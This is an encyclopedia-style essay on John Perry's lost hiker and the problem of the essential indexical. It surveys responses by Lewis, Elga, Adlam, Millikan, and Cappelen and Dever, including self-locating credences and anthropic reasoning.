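# John Perry's lost hiker: not knowing where you are despite a complete map

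## What Perry's hiker knows and what he lacks

The lost hiker is an example from John Perry's *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), a paper in the philosophy of mind and language about beliefs that people naturally state with words such as "I", "now" and "this". A man stands beside a lake that he has written about. He knows the way home from it, but he stays where he is because he does not realise which lake it is. Perry argued that the standard philosophical account of belief cannot accommodate what this man lacks. Philosophers still disagree about what he lacks, and some think it is nothing unusual.

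Perry's hiker is the author of *Hiker's Guide to the Desolation Wilderness*. He is standing beside Gilmore Lake, looking at the Mt. Tallac trail where it leaves the lake and climbs the mountain. He wants to get out of the wilderness, and he believes the best way out from Gilmore Lake is to take the Mt. Tallac trail up to the Cathedral Peaks trail, then follow the Floating Island trail to Spring Creek Tract Road. But he cannot tell whether he is at Gilmore Lake looking at Mt. Tallac, at Clyde Lake looking at Jack's Peak, or at Eagle Lake looking at one of the Maggie Peaks, so he does not move. Then he sets off along the Mt. Tallac trail. If someone asked him what had changed, he would say he had come to believe that "this is the Mt. Tallac trail and that is Gilmore Lake". Perry does not say how the hiker came to believe this.

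Philosophers often retell Perry's examples, but de Ponte complains in *Demystifying the Myth* that the lessons they draw often have little in common with his. In the usual summary, the hiker has a complete map, or knows every fact there is, and lacks only the thought "I am here". Perry's hiker knows a guidebook that he wrote himself, and it does not record where he is standing that afternoon. He therefore also lacks an ordinary fact, which a ranger with binoculars could know, that the author of the *Hiker's Guide* is beside Gilmore Lake. So the story alone cannot establish that someone might know all the ordinary facts and still be lost. Philosophers use stranger cases to argue for that conclusion, such as the two all-knowing gods David Lewis imagined in 1979, the year Perry published the hiker story. Perry had come closer to it in *Frege on Demonstratives* (1977), where an amnesiac named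 Rudolf Lingens, lost in the Stanford library, reads his own biography and a detailed account of the library and still cannot say who or where he is.

The hiker's words also differ from the summary's. He says "this" and "that" about a trail and a lake in front of him. Both words are indexicals, meaning that their reference depends on who uses them, where and when. The standard list, which Perry's *Indexicals and Demonstratives* (1997) takes from the philosopher David Kaplan, also includes "I", "you", "here", "now" and "today". Kaplan set demonstratives such as "that" apart from the rest, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indexicals*. "I" refers to the speaker no matter what the speaker points at, but the reference of "that" depends partly on a pointing gesture or on what the speaker has in mind.

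Perry thought it plausible that "this" and "that" add nothing to the puzzle. "That is Gilmore Lake" may just mean "What I see now in front of me is Gilmore Lake". Similarly, "here" may just mean "where I am now". That leaves "I" and "now", and he thought neither could replace the other. If he is right, the hiker's trouble over the lake is trouble over how he himself is related to it at that moment.

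### Two campers and an exam

Perry's paper gives two more examples besides the hiker. Perry once followed a trail of spilled sugar around a supermarket counter, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realized that he was that shopper. In the other example, a professor who correctly believes that the department meeting starts at noon sits motionless in his office at noon, and gets up to go only when he comes to believe that it starts now. Perry calls such beliefs *locating beliefs*, beliefs about where one is, when it is and who one is.

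Perry calls the indexicals in these explanations essential because replacing them with other words for the same thing spoils the explanation. Suppose he had said that he stopped his cart because he came to believe that John Perry was making a mess. A listener would accept this, but only by assuming that Perry believed he was John Perry. If he had believed he was de Gaulle, "I came to believe that de Gaulle is making a mess" would have explained equally well why he stopped.

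To isolate what such beliefs add, Perry imagines two lost campers who trust the same guidebook but disagree about where they are. One thinks, say, that they are at Gilmore Lake, the other that they are at Clyde Lake. If each went through the guidebook marking sentences "true", they might mark exactly the same ones. Their disagreement will matter as soon as they have to choose a path, but the marked guidebooks need not show it.

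The hiker could take a true-false exam twice, before and after he works out where he is. He would answer "Mt. Tallac is higher than either of the Maggie Peaks" the same way both times, as he would have at home in Berkeley. His answer to "That is Gilmore Lake in front of me" would change from "False" or "Unsure" to "True". Perry expects only the answers to sentences with indexicals to change.

This is a problem for what Perry calls the doctrine of propositions, a view he finds in the German logician Gottlob Frege. On this view, belief is a relation between a believer and a proposition, which is what a clause beginning with "that" picks out. A proposition is true or false absolutely, not just for one person or at one time. Propositions also differ when the concepts in them differ, even if they are about the same things. For example, Jimmy Carter might believe that Atlanta is the capital of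 Georgia without believing that Atlanta is the capital of the largest state east of the Mississippi.

The sentence "This is Gilmore Lake" is true when said at Gilmore Lake and false when said at Clyde Lake, so it does not identify a proposition on its own. A defender of the doctrine has to find the concept that "this" or "I" stands in for on each occasion. Perry rejects the doctrine because, he argues, every candidate fails.

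### The repairs

Treating "I" as shorthand for a description that fits only the speaker does not explain why Perry checked his own cart. In the supermarket he might have been thinking of himself as the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway store west of the Mississippi. But the belief that this philosopher was making a mess would lead Perry to check his own cart only if he also believed "I am that philosopher," which uses the indexical again. The description may also be wrong. If Perry had forgotten that he had shaved and gone to the A & P instead, the proposition about the bearded philosopher in Safeway would be false, but his belief that he was making a mess would still be true.

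The same difficulty arises for the ordinary fact missing from the guidebook. If the ranger announces over a loudspeaker that the author of the *Hiker's Guide* is beside Gilmore Lake, the hiker will start walking, because he believes he is the author. If a blow to the head had made him forget that he ever wrote a book, he might think the announcement was about someone else and stay where he was.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) raises a fair objection to this line of argument. People in everyday situations nearly always have some description that they take to fit only themselves, so ordinary information does end their ignorance. Replying that it does so only through a further belief about oneself assumes the theory that the example was meant to support. The case of the shaved philosopher is less open to this objection, because the description is wrong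 but the belief is still true.

Another repair replaces the description in the proposition with the thing itself. Philosophers call this *de re* belief, belief about a particular object however the believer thinks of it. For example, if Patrick believes that the dean is wise, and the dean is Frank's neighbour, one can in some circumstances properly report that Patrick believes Frank's neighbour to be wise, even though Patrick does not know Frank. Likewise, one might say that Perry came to believe, of John Perry, that he was making a mess. Perry agrees that he believed this but denies that it explains why he stopped. Suppose there are mirrors at the ends of the aisle, and in one of them he sees himself with a leaking sack but does not realise who it is. He points and truly says, "I believe that he is making a mess." He then believes, of John Perry, that he is making a mess, but he pushes his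 cart faster instead of stopping.

The professor's case shows the failure even more clearly, as Cohen (2008) explains in *Perry*, a handout for a philosophy course. "Now" refers to noon, so if the proposition contains noon itself, it is the proposition that the meeting starts at noon. The professor already believed this while he sat in his chair.

Perhaps the mistake was to demand that propositions be true or false absolutely. Logicians had already worked with propositions that are true at one time and false at another, and the idea extends to persons. A proposition would then be a function from a person and a time to a truth value. "I am tired now" would be true at the pair ⟨*a*, *t*⟩ if and only if *a* is tired at *t*. On this view, "I am making a mess" identifies a complete proposition, with no concept missing.

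Perry replies that belief in such a proposition does not distinguish the person who acts from anyone else. The other shoppers may believe that "I am making a mess" is true for Perry at that time. A reader of his paper may believe it too, but the reader does not act on it. Requiring that the belief be held by that same person at that same time does not solve the problem. In Perry's example, a professor researching indexicals writes "My meeting starts now" on his blackboard. For hours he has believed that this is true for him at noon. When noon arrives, the person and the time match, but he stays seated. To get up, he would also have to believe that they match, which means believing that the time in question is *now*.

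This argument is weaker than the ones about descriptions and mirrors. It assumes that anyone who believes a relativized proposition believes it to be true *for* some person at some time. Lewis's theory of centered worlds, which develops the same general idea, does not make that assumption. On the reading that de Ponte calls standard, Lewis holds that a person with such a belief attributes a property to himself. The professor at his blackboard has not yet attributed to himself the property of having a meeting that is starting, so Lewis has no reason to expect him to stand up.

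The last proposal keeps absolute truth and gives up the idea that propositions are open to everyone. On this view, when Perry thought "I am making a mess", he believed a proposition that only he could express. Likewise, anyone could express what the professor meant at noon by "The meeting starts now", but only at noon. Frege seems to have accepted something similar for "I", writing that each person is presented to himself in a way he is presented to no one else.

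Perry says that he has no knock-down argument against this proposal, and that it will suit anyone who has other grounds for believing in a universe of private perspectives. He believes in one common world, and does not think that indexicals give him a reason to stop believing in it. He had explained some of his doubts two years earlier, in his paper on Frege. A private concept of oneself would have to be simple, since anyone who grasps the parts of a complex concept can put them together. It would also have to fit only one person, and Perry saw no reason to think that he had any simple feature that nobody else has. Even if he had one, he could hardly compare it with other people's features to confirm that it was unique. "Now" would need the same treatment as "I", so each moment would have its own primitive way of being presented, available only at that moment. Perry found this very implausible.

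### What the campers share

Perry begins his own answer by imagining lost campers all over the wilderness taking the exam. Among those who mark "This is Gilmore Lake" as true, one may be at Gilmore Lake, another at Clyde Lake, and a third at Eagle Lake. If they have the standard guidebook and want to leave, we can expect each to take the path up the mountain above the shallow end of the lake in front of them. In one sense they all do the same thing, and it would be odd if nothing in their minds explained it.

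Yet there is no proposition that they all believe in virtue of that answer, because they do not all take the same lake to be Gilmore Lake. The camper at Clyde Lake wrongly believes of Clyde Lake that it is Gilmore Lake, while the camper at Gilmore Lake rightly believes this of Gilmore Lake. Perry proposes that they share a *belief state*, an inner condition that, together with their desires and other states, leads them to act as they do. Sentences with indexicals are useful for sorting people by belief state, but what a person believes by being in the state also depends on who and where the person is, and when. The mistake in the doctrine of propositions was the assumption that people in the same state must believe the same thing.

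A person can also keep believing the same thing while his belief state changes. As noon comes and goes, the professor may pass from "The meeting will begin" to "The meeting is beginning" to "The meeting has begun". He believes throughout that the meeting begins at noon, but he believes it by being in different states, and he prepares, hurries or apologises accordingly. Rip Van Winkle fails to make this adjustment. He wakes after twenty years in the same belief states he fell asleep in, and most of what he now believes by being in them, such as that he is a young man, is false.

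The hiker's case is like the professor's. He lacked the belief state that goes with "That is Gilmore Lake", though he never doubted that Gilmore Lake is Gilmore Lake or that the Mt. Tallac trail is the way out from it. When he enters that state, he may also come to believe new propositions, such as that the author of the *Hiker's Guide* is at Gilmore Lake, but the ranger believes that too and feels no urge to climb Mt. Tallac. Perry can also keep what was attractive in the idea of private propositions. Anyone can believe that John Perry is making a mess, and anyone can be in the state that goes with "I am making a mess", but only John Perry can have that belief by being in that state.

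Perry took the problem from Hector-Neri Castañeda, whom he credits with having made many of his points in the 1960s. Castañeda had argued that the "he himself" in "he knows that he himself is rich" cannot be replaced by a name, a description or another indexical. *The Irreducibility of the Indexical 'I'* reproduces his example of the editor of *Soul*. The editor can know that he himself is a millionaire without knowing that the editor of *Soul* is a millionaire, or vice versa. For example, a man who has just become editor and has not heard the news may know that he is rich but have no opinion about the editor's wealth.

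Perry drew on Kaplan's distinction between the *character* of an indexical, the fixed rule that determines its referent in each setting, and its *content*, the referent it has in a given setting. Perry's belief states correspond roughly to characters, and what is believed corresponds to contents. He wrote in 1977 that his approach came from trying to use Kaplan's ideas to answer Castañeda's questions.

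Perry acknowledged that his account is a sketch. He did not explain in detail what makes two people's belief states the same, remarking only that sincere and articulate adults in a given state will be disposed to utter the corresponding sentence. Calado Barbosa and Perini-Santos argue in *For Their Eyes Only* (2022) that even this assumption is problematic. In *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022), Perry complained that many readers had wrongly taken him to mean that the hiker has a word like "this" in his head. Seeing a lake informs a person about what is in front of him without any inner label marking the lake as *this* one. Perry meant that the indexical was essential to what the speaker's words convey to someone else. A companion who hears the hiker say "That is Gilmore Lake" can work out why he has started up the trail, but could not work this out from "Gilmore Lake is Gilmore Lake."

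## Ignorance of one's place in a fully known world, and anthropic reasoning

The hiker's guidebook leaves out a great deal, including where its author is, so it cannot show whether a complete description of the world would still leave something out. Rudolf Lingens, the amnesiac in the Stanford library, comes close to having such a description. In *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (1979), Lewis described his reading as a process of elimination. The more Lingens reads, the fewer possible worlds he might be living in. In the limit, he would know that a Rudolf Lingens with no memory is standing in aisle five on floor six of the Main Library. He still could not tell from the books that he is that man, because the library has no map with a dot marking where the map hangs.

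Lewis's two gods have even less to go on than Lingens, who can at least see the shelves around him. The gods live in the same world and know which world it is. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts, but neither knows which one he is. Lewis suggests that they may see every part of their world equally well, and so cannot tell where they are looking from.

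By a proposition Lewis means a set of possible worlds, those in which it is true. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The gods know which world is theirs, so they know every proposition that is true in it.
2. Each god is ignorant of which mountain he lives on.
3. If he found out, he would know more than he does now.
4. He would not know more propositions, because there are none left for him to learn.
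5. So what he lacks is not knowledge of a proposition.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this with Frank Jackson's knowledge argument against materialism, which also imagines someone who has all the knowledge of one kind but still has something to learn. Such arguments depend on their cases being possible, and Lewis does little to show that his is, beyond saying that it surely is. He does answer the objection that there may be a second world just like the first except that the gods have changed places, and that the gods do not know which of the two worlds is theirs. Lewis replies that they could know this too, and each would still not know which of the two mountains in his world he lives on.

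Lewis's solution is that to believe something is to ascribe a property to oneself. A god who found out where he was would ascribe to himself the property of living on the tallest mountain, which the other god lacks. Ordinary beliefs work the same way, so to believe that a certain glue dissolves in acetone is to ascribe to oneself the property of living in a world where it does. Philosophers usually state the theory with *centered worlds*, which are triples ⟨*w*, *i*, *t*⟩ of a possible world, an individual in it and a time. Each triple represents being that individual at that time in that world. A property corresponds to the set of centered worlds in which *i* has it.

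On Lewis's account, Perry's campers who mark "This is Gilmore Lake" as true all believe the same thing. Each ascribes to himself the property of facing Gilmore Lake, and only the one who is facing it is right. Perry said that they share a belief state but believe different things. Lewis thought that Perry's scheme worked as well as his own, but doubted that its extra complexity had any benefit.

While the hiker stands still, his beliefs leave open centered worlds in which the marked man is beside any of the three lakes. When he sets off, he has ruled out all but those at Gilmore Lake. Unlike the gods, he also doesn't know where the guidebook's author is, which is an ordinary fact about the world, so he doesn't know which world he lives in either.

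### Looking oneself up

If the hiker had a complete map, he could search it for any description that fitted only him, such as a man with a blister on his left heel who is looking at a trail that leaves a lake and climbs a mountain. If the map showed exactly one such man, he would have found himself. He could still be lost only if everything he could tell about himself fitted more than one position on the map, or if, like the gods, he had no viewpoint to describe.

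Lewis replies that such a search works only with a further belief about oneself. Lingens may learn from his books that only Rudolf Lingens has shelves like these in front of him, but to conclude that he is Lingens, he must already believe that he himself has such shelves in front of him. This supports the claim that no map is enough by itself, but it doesn't show that the hiker is any more lost, since he has had the extra belief all along.

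Ignorance of the stricter kind therefore requires duplicates, or at least people who cannot work out from their evidence which of them they are. In another of Lewis's cases, Lingens knows he is in one of two libraries. The way out is down if he is on floor six at Stanford, and up if he is on a low floor of the Widener stacks. He knows from the books that there is an amnesiac lost in each library. Suppose that both go down. That is good for Lingens if he is the one at Stanford and bad if he is the one at Widener, but both outcomes occur in the same world, about 3,000 miles apart. A theory has to distinguish positions within that world to represent what he is deciding between.

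Robert Stalnaker resists even this, holding that ignorance of one's place is always ignorance about the world, as Schwarz explains in *Stalnaker on self-location II*. The two amnesiacs may have exactly similar thoughts, but the thoughts are separate events. Lingens does not know whether the world is one where *this* thought occurs at Stanford or one where it occurs at Widener. Schwarz objects that the view credits people with knowledge they cannot have. Even someone with no information at all would know exactly who and where he was, on the supposition that the world was a certain way. Stalnaker's proposal would also require a complete map to single out one of two exactly similar thoughts as the reader's own, which is very close to adding the dot.

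### Credences over lakes

The hiker can have degrees of confidence about where he is. Suppose he gives each of the three lakes a credence of 1/3, and a certain landmark is visible with probability 0.9 at Gilmore Lake and 0.3 at each of the others. If he sees the landmark, Bayes' rule multiplies each starting credence by the probability of the sighting at that lake, which gives 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. Dividing by their total, 0.5, gives new credences of 0.6 for Gilmore Lake and 0.2 for each of the others. Seeing a second, independent landmark with the same probabilities would raise his credence in Gilmore Lake to about 0.82.

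Now suppose two hikers, one at Gilmore Lake and one at Clyde Lake, are exact duplicates in exactly similar surroundings, and both know this. Whatever one sees, the other sees too. Every observation is therefore equally probable at either lake, so Bayes' rule leaves a hiker's credence that he is at Gilmore Lake unchanged, whether it started at 0.5 or 0.9.

Elga, in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004), argues that he should begin at 0.5. His principle is that "similar centered worlds deserve equal credence", where two centered worlds are similar if they belong to the same possible world and the people marked in them could not tell their situations apart. Without the restriction to one possible world, everyone would have to think it as likely as not that he was a brain in a vat in some other possible world, which Elga calls absurd. In the example that gives the paper its title,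 Dr. Evil learns that a duplicate of him exists, and that its makers will torture it unless it surrenders. Elga concludes that Dr. Evil should be 50% confident that he is the duplicate, and should surrender.

He supports the principle with a coin. Researchers copy a sleeping man called Al, and they also toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads. The toss has no effect on the copying. Elga makes three claims about the credences of a man who wakes up not knowing whether he is Al or the copy:

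1. His credence in heads should be 10%.
2. It should also be 10% on the supposition that he is Al.
3. It should also be 10% on the supposition that *either* the coin landed heads and he is Al, *or* it landed tails and he is the copy.

By the second claim, "tails and I am Al" has nine times the credence of "heads and I am Al". By the third, "tails and I am the copy" also has nine times the credence of "heads and I am Al". The two tails possibilities are therefore equal, and since tails has 90% in total, each has 45%. "Heads and I am Al" has a ninth of that, 5%, which leaves 5% for "heads and I am the copy". Adding the 45% and 5% for the two possibilities in which he is Al, he should be 50% confident that he is Al.

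The argument depends on the third claim. Elga defends it with a version in which the researchers wake only Al if the coin lands heads and only the copy if it lands tails. The man who wakes knows exactly what the third claim assumes, and he has learned nothing about how the coin landed. He remembers being Al, but the copy would too. If he trusted that memory, he would be confident of heads however the coin had landed.

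Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, objects that such principles confuse risk with uncertainty, since having no idea which lake one is at is different from knowing that the chances are even. He also argues that indifference principles can produce incoherent results. With infinitely many duplicates, for example, equal credences would all have to be zero, and so could not add up to one. A defender can restrict the principle to finite cases, so the objection about risk is more serious.

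### Adlam's distinction

Adlam takes the complaint much further in *Against Self-Location* (2024). She calls self-locating uncertainty *pure* when all the positions a person might occupy belong to the same possible world, and *superficial* when they belong to different ones. If she wakes without an alarm and wonders what time it is, her uncertainty is superficial, because in each possible world she woke at exactly one time that morning, and biological processes determined which.

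Perry's hiker is uncertain in the superficial way. He walked to one lake and not to the others, so the three possibilities belong to different worlds. He can base his credences on how far he walked or how often people stray from the trail, and a ranger looking for him could use the same figures. A duplicate wondering which lake he is at has nothing similar to use. There are facts about how a hiker came to be at each lake, but no process determined which of those hikers he would be.

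Adlam argues that no assignment of credences in the pure cases is rationally compelling, partly on the basis of a betting example in *Questioning Self-Location*. Researchers make seven duplicates of a person and dye their hair seven different colours. Before looking in a mirror, each duplicate bets on her own hair colour. If they want to maximise their total winnings, they should bet as if all seven colours were equally likely. If they learn that the red-haired one will die too soon to spend her winnings, they may prefer to bet as if red were impossible. Their goal determines which odds they should use, and no further evidence could show that other odds would serve that goal better. Adlam concludes that for practical purposes these credences only reflect how much the duplicates care about one another.

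Her other argument is about how to divide up the possibilities. Indifference between "one" and "not one" gives a die a 1/2 chance of landing on one, while indifference between its six faces gives 1/6. People settle such questions by looking at how someone throws the die. In the pure cases there is no throw, so nothing makes it right to count each person as one possibility. She also rejects Elga's third claim. When the researchers wake only one man, his uncertainty becomes superficial, because "Al woke" and "the copy woke" are true in different worlds. In her view, what he should believe then doesn't show what he should have believed on the same supposition when both were awake.

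In *Center Indifference and Skepticism* (2024), Builes defends a principle like Elga's. He asks us to suppose that two duplicate hikers know the one at Clyde Lake is about to be tortured, and that one of them is confident he is at Gilmore Lake. His twin has the same evidence and the same confidence, so each thinks that he is probably safe and that the other probably is not. Builes finds it strange that two people with the same evidence should be forced to disagree in this way, and they avoid it only by dividing their credence evenly between the two lakes. Adlam replies that the disagreement is a fault only if there is a uniquely rational credence, which is the point in dispute.

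That answer is consistent, but a variant of Elga's case shows a drawback. Suppose the duplicate hikers each toss a fair coin, and both then learn that exactly one coin landed heads. A hiker who sees heads can now ask whether the man who tossed heads is at Gilmore Lake. This is an ordinary question about two coins, and the probability that the man is there is 1/2. If the hiker began with a credence of 0.9 that he was at Gilmore Lake, he must drop to 0.5 on news that was equally probable at both lakes. Seeing tails would have required the same drop, so he could have predicted it before tossing. Adlam can accept this, because she thinks no rule for revising pure credences is compelling either. People who want their credences to be coherent over time have a reason to start at 0.5.

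### When the number of observers is unknown

The duplicates at the lakes know what their world contains. Anthropic reasoning also deals with uncertainty about the world itself. Suppose a fair coin is tossed, and one observer is created if it lands heads, nine if it lands tails. The observers wake in rooms that are identical except for their numbers. If the coin landed heads, the only observer is in room 1. Each observer knows this setup but cannot see their room number. How confident should an observer be that the coin landed tails?

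Suppose there is one observer if a fair coin lands heads and nine if it lands tails. The self-indication assumption counts a person as more likely to exist where there are more observers. It weights each outcome by its chance times its number of observers, 1/2 × 1 for heads and 1/2 × 9 for tails, so the credence in tails is 9/10. The self-sampling assumption, which is due to Nick Bostrom, leaves the credence in tails at 1/2 and treats the person as a random observer within whichever world is actual, so each of the nine tails positions gets 1/18.

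The rules disagree again when an observer learns that she is in room 1. Under the first rule, her credence in tails falls from 9/10 to 1/2. Under the second, it falls from 1/2 to 1/10, because she was certain to be in room 1 if the coin landed heads but had only a one-in-nine chance of being there if it landed tails. On the Doomsday argument, which applies the second rule's reasoning to the order of human births, a person's early place in that order is evidence that fewer humans are still to come than she would otherwise expect.

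Each rule has an awkward consequence. If tails produced a trillion observers, the first rule would make everyone almost certain of tails before anyone had looked at the coin. Under the second, if room 1 is always occupied before the toss, an occupant who is told she is in room 1 would have to give a credence of 1/10 to tails on a fair coin that nobody has tossed yet. Philosophers have not settled the best-known dispute over such credences, the Sleeping Beauty problem.

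Perry's hiker case doesn't settle the dispute between the two anthropic rules either. The rules disagree only when the possible worlds differ in how many people one might be, and each of the hiker's three possibilities contains one lost hiker. Weighting by the number of hikers therefore changes nothing, and both rules give each lake a probability of 1/3. The case is still a good reason to have credences about where one is.

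In some cosmological cases they may differ enormously. Some leading models predict vast numbers of Boltzmann brains, which form by chance in empty space and briefly have experiences just like a human being's. Dogramaci, Goldstein and two colleagues argue in *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability*, a draft of August 2026, that evidence for such a model would force anyone who accepts indifference into one of two kinds of scepticism: rejecting what the scientific method recommends, or concluding that she herself is massively hallucinating. Two of the four had argued in 2025 that indifference has absurd consequences of other kinds. Pittard replied in *Advancing the Boltzmann Brain Skeptical Challenge* that those arguments rest on confusions, and the draft largely concedes this, but the sceptical threat remains.

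The draft therefore examines a bias against positions whose occupants are deceived, and finds that it also has a drawback. Suppose an undeceived person lives on Monday, and a fair coin then decides whether the person who lives on Tuesday will be deceived (heads) or undeceived (tails). Suppose also that a deceived position has a tenth of the weight of an undeceived one in the same world. Someone who knows that it is Monday should give heads a probability of 1/2, so the two Monday positions must have equal weight. Heads then has a total weight of 1.1 and tails has 2, so the prior probability of heads is about 0.35 even though the coin is fair.

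In *Time's Arrow and Self-Locating Probability*, Chen (2020) finds a related difficulty in physics. The standard explanation of why entropy increases needs an assumption about where in cosmic history we are. With a different assumption, the rival theory that the order around us is a random fluctuation fits the evidence equally well.

### When "now" and "here" move

Some philosophers would keep the probability of heads at 1/2 both before and after the observer learns that she is in room 1. *Time-Slice Rationality and Self-Locating Belief* defends the principle behind this view, that purely indexical information is never evidence about non-indexical matters. But with nine equally likely rooms on tails, Bayes' rule requires the probability to change when she learns which room she is in. Anyone who takes this view therefore has to revise the rule, and there is a separate reason to think it needs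 revising.

Ordinary Bayesian updating sets the new credence in *A* to the old credence in *A* given the evidence *E*, which is *P*(*A* and *E*) / *P*(*E*). If *P*(*A*) is 1, the result is always 1, so no evidence can undo a certainty. Suppose a signpost at noon makes the hiker certain he is at Gilmore Lake, and he then wanders off through the trees. He should soon stop being certain, although the signpost was right and he has learned nothing against it. Bayes' rule assumes that the truth of what he believes doesn't change while he gathers evidence, but "I am at Gilmore Lake" became false when he walked away.

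A person can also go from certainty to doubt without moving. Elga takes an example from Stalnaker in which O'Leary is locked in the trunk of his car at 9:00. O'Leary knows that he will wake briefly at 1:00 and again at 2:00, and that by the second time he will have forgotten the first. At 9:00 he is certain of the time, so his credence in "it is 1:00" is zero. When he wakes at 1:00, he should be unsure whether it is 1:00 or 2:00, but Bayes' rule cannot raise a credence of zero.

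In *Some Rational Constraints on Self-Locating Belief*, Dorr (2008) adjusts the content of a belief for the time that has passed, so that the noon credence in "I will be at the junction in an hour" bears on the one o'clock credence in "I am at the junction". A hiker who has lost track of time does not know how large an adjustment to make. The blog post *Self-locating belief and diachronic Dutch Books* describes a two-step rule that several philosophers have defended. Someone who sees a junction first rules out the worlds in which he never sees it. Then, in each remaining world, he moves the marked position to the moment when he sees it. This works if the experience happens only once in each world. O'Leary has the same experience twice, and the rule's defenders differ mainly over how to handle such cases.

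Dogramaci and colleagues calculate what a person should believe now from her present evidence and a fixed prior probability for every position in every world, without using her earlier credences. O'Leary's certainty at 9:00 therefore causes no trouble. But the prior has to specify how probable the 1:00 and 2:00 positions are relative to each other, and Elga and Adlam disagree about that.

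## The sceptics: does action need a belief about where one is?

Philosophers use the hiker to support two claims. The first is that locating beliefs do not fit the doctrine of propositions, so a theory of belief needs something more, such as Perry's belief states or Lewis's centered worlds. The second is that nobody could act without such beliefs. One can accept either claim without the other. Perry made the first, and he later denied having made the second in this general form. Prosser (2015), in *Why Are Indexicals Essential?*, defends a limited version of the second but does not think it calls for a special kind of content. Sceptics deny that beliefs expressed with indexicals have the special role that Perry and Lewis give them, though they do not all deny the same thing.

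### A private name for oneself

In *The Myth of the Essential Indexical* (1990, later expanded), Millikan accepts that people have a special way of thinking about themselves and need it to act, but she denies that it is indexical.

Her argument begins with what it takes to understand an indexical. Suppose a woman receives a postcard from Barcelona that says "I am leaving for a few days in Rome". She knows that "I" refers to whoever wrote the card, but she cannot identify the writer from that word alone, which is why the writer, Alvin, had to sign it. The word does not help her find Alvin either, because she cannot work out where he is from the fact that he wrote the card she is holding.

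An indexical in thought would have to work the same way. Its reference would change with its setting, and the thinker would have to check the setting to find out what it referred to. But nobody has to check whose head a thought is in before knowing whom it is about. Millikan therefore suggests that a person's way of thinking of herself is more like a private name, which refers to the same person every time. She writes her own as "@RM". Unlike "Ruth Millikan", this name is connected to her abilities, because she knows how to directly move the person she thinks of as @RM. If she had amnesia and heard that a bear was approaching Ruth Millikan, she would not run until she connected the two names.

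"Now" is harder to treat as a name, because it refers to a different time whenever someone uses it. Millikan compares the professor's thought that the meeting is starting to the tail splash a beaver makes to warn of danger. The time of the splash stands for the time of the danger, much as a centimetre in a life-size drawing stands for a centimetre. She thinks the splash and the thought, like the drawing, contain nothing indexical.

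If Millikan is right, philosophers have misnamed what the hiker gained, but he still gained something that a ranger's description could not give him. Her view is closer to Perry's than her paper's title suggests, since Perry does not believe in inner indexicals either.

### Superman in the supermarket

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go further. In *The Inessential Indexical* (2013) they call the entire topic an illusion, and they retell the supermarket story to show why. A shopper is looking for Clark Kent, to tell him that he is making a mess. He keeps passing Superman without speaking to him, then realises that Superman is Clark Kent, stops searching and tells him about the mess. We can explain why the shopper spoke up by saying that he came to believe that Superman was making a mess, but not by saying that he came to believe that Clark Kent was making a mess, because he believed that from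 the start. Neither name is an indexical, so the trouble that Perry noticed can arise with any two names for one thing, a problem Frege had already made famous.

Ofra Magidor makes a similar argument in *The Myth of the De Se* (2015), where "de se" means "about oneself". She argues mainly against Lewis. De Ponte points out that she discusses Perry's own proposal only in a footnote, where she allows that it may be able to deal with Frege's problem in general.

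Perry replied in a short book, *Revisiting the Essential Indexical*. De Ponte reports that one of his complaints is that Cappelen and Dever treat his examples as cases in which replacing one name for a thing with another can make a true sentence false. When Perry says "I am making a mess" and "John Perry is making a mess", both are true or both are false, but they explain different things. The correction is fair, but Cappelen and Dever could restate their point, because replacing "Superman" with "Clark Kent" also changes what a sentence explains.

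A more damaging reply is that the Superman story is about believing the same thing in two ways, while Perry also had examples of people who believe different things in the same way. In one, a man called Heimson believes that he is the philosopher David Hume. He and Hume would both say "I am Hume", but only Hume would be right. The campers who take three different lakes for Gilmore Lake are another example. Cappelen and Dever regard such cases as irrelevant, but grouping the campers by their shared way of believing let Perry predict what each of them would do, and the Superman story provides no other way to predict this.

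In his 2022 paper, Perry connects this pattern with how animals are built. Someone in a bar who sees a waiter put down a full mug learns about the mug and also that he has a beer in front of him, so he reaches out and drinks. Anyone with arms and lips could do the same in another bar, with another mug. Perry calls this *efficiency*. The same movement gets different people different beers, just as the same sentence lets different people say different things. He thinks evolution could hardly have worked without it, because one design has to serve millions of creatures in different places.

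### Explaining an action without "I"

Cappelen and Dever also attack the claim about action directly. Suppose François is about to be shot and ducks under a table. On the usual account, a full explanation of why he ducked has to include his belief that he is François, from which he infers "I am about to be shot". Cappelen and Dever (2017), in *Action Without the First Person Perspective*, defend a shorter explanation:

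- François believes that François is about to be shot.
- He wants François not to be shot.
- He believes that if François ducks under the table, François will not be shot.
- François ducks under the table.

They call this an *impersonal* explanation and hold that it can be complete. In another of their examples, Herman sees that Nora is in danger and closes a door to protect her. None of the beliefs and desires in the explanation is about Herman. In Magidor's example, a woman intends that Oxfam receive a donation and reaches into her pocket for a banknote. She doesn't need a separate intention about her hand, any more than she needs one about her shoulder blade.

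An obvious objection is that François's friends may also believe that he is about to be shot and want him to survive, but they do not duck. Cappelen and Dever answered this with their *action inventory model*, in which each agent has a stock of actions he can perform and constantly compares his intentions with it. He acts when he notices a match, and an intention that matches nothing in the stock has no effect. François and his friends may all intend that François duck, but only François can perform that action.

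In the 2017 paper, Cappelen and Dever say they meant this only as a "proof of concept", one way action could work without beliefs about oneself. Critics had taken it as a theory of how people act. Cappelen and Dever also describe several other ways action could work. In one, a helpful god moves François under the table whenever he believes that François is in danger. In another, a distracted chief executive has assistants who monitor his brain and bring him a beer when he wants one, so he never needs to know where the beer is. They need only one possible case, because they are arguing against the claim that *every* action requires a belief about oneself.

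### The hiker as a test

The hiker intended to leave by the Mt. Tallac trail. Walking up that trail was in his inventory, since it was in front of him and he was able to walk. His intention therefore matched something he could do, but he stood still. The model can allow for this, because it requires the agent to *notice* the match, and the hiker hadn't. But noticing the match was all he still needed to do to set off, so the model explains his setting off only if it also explains what noticing involves.

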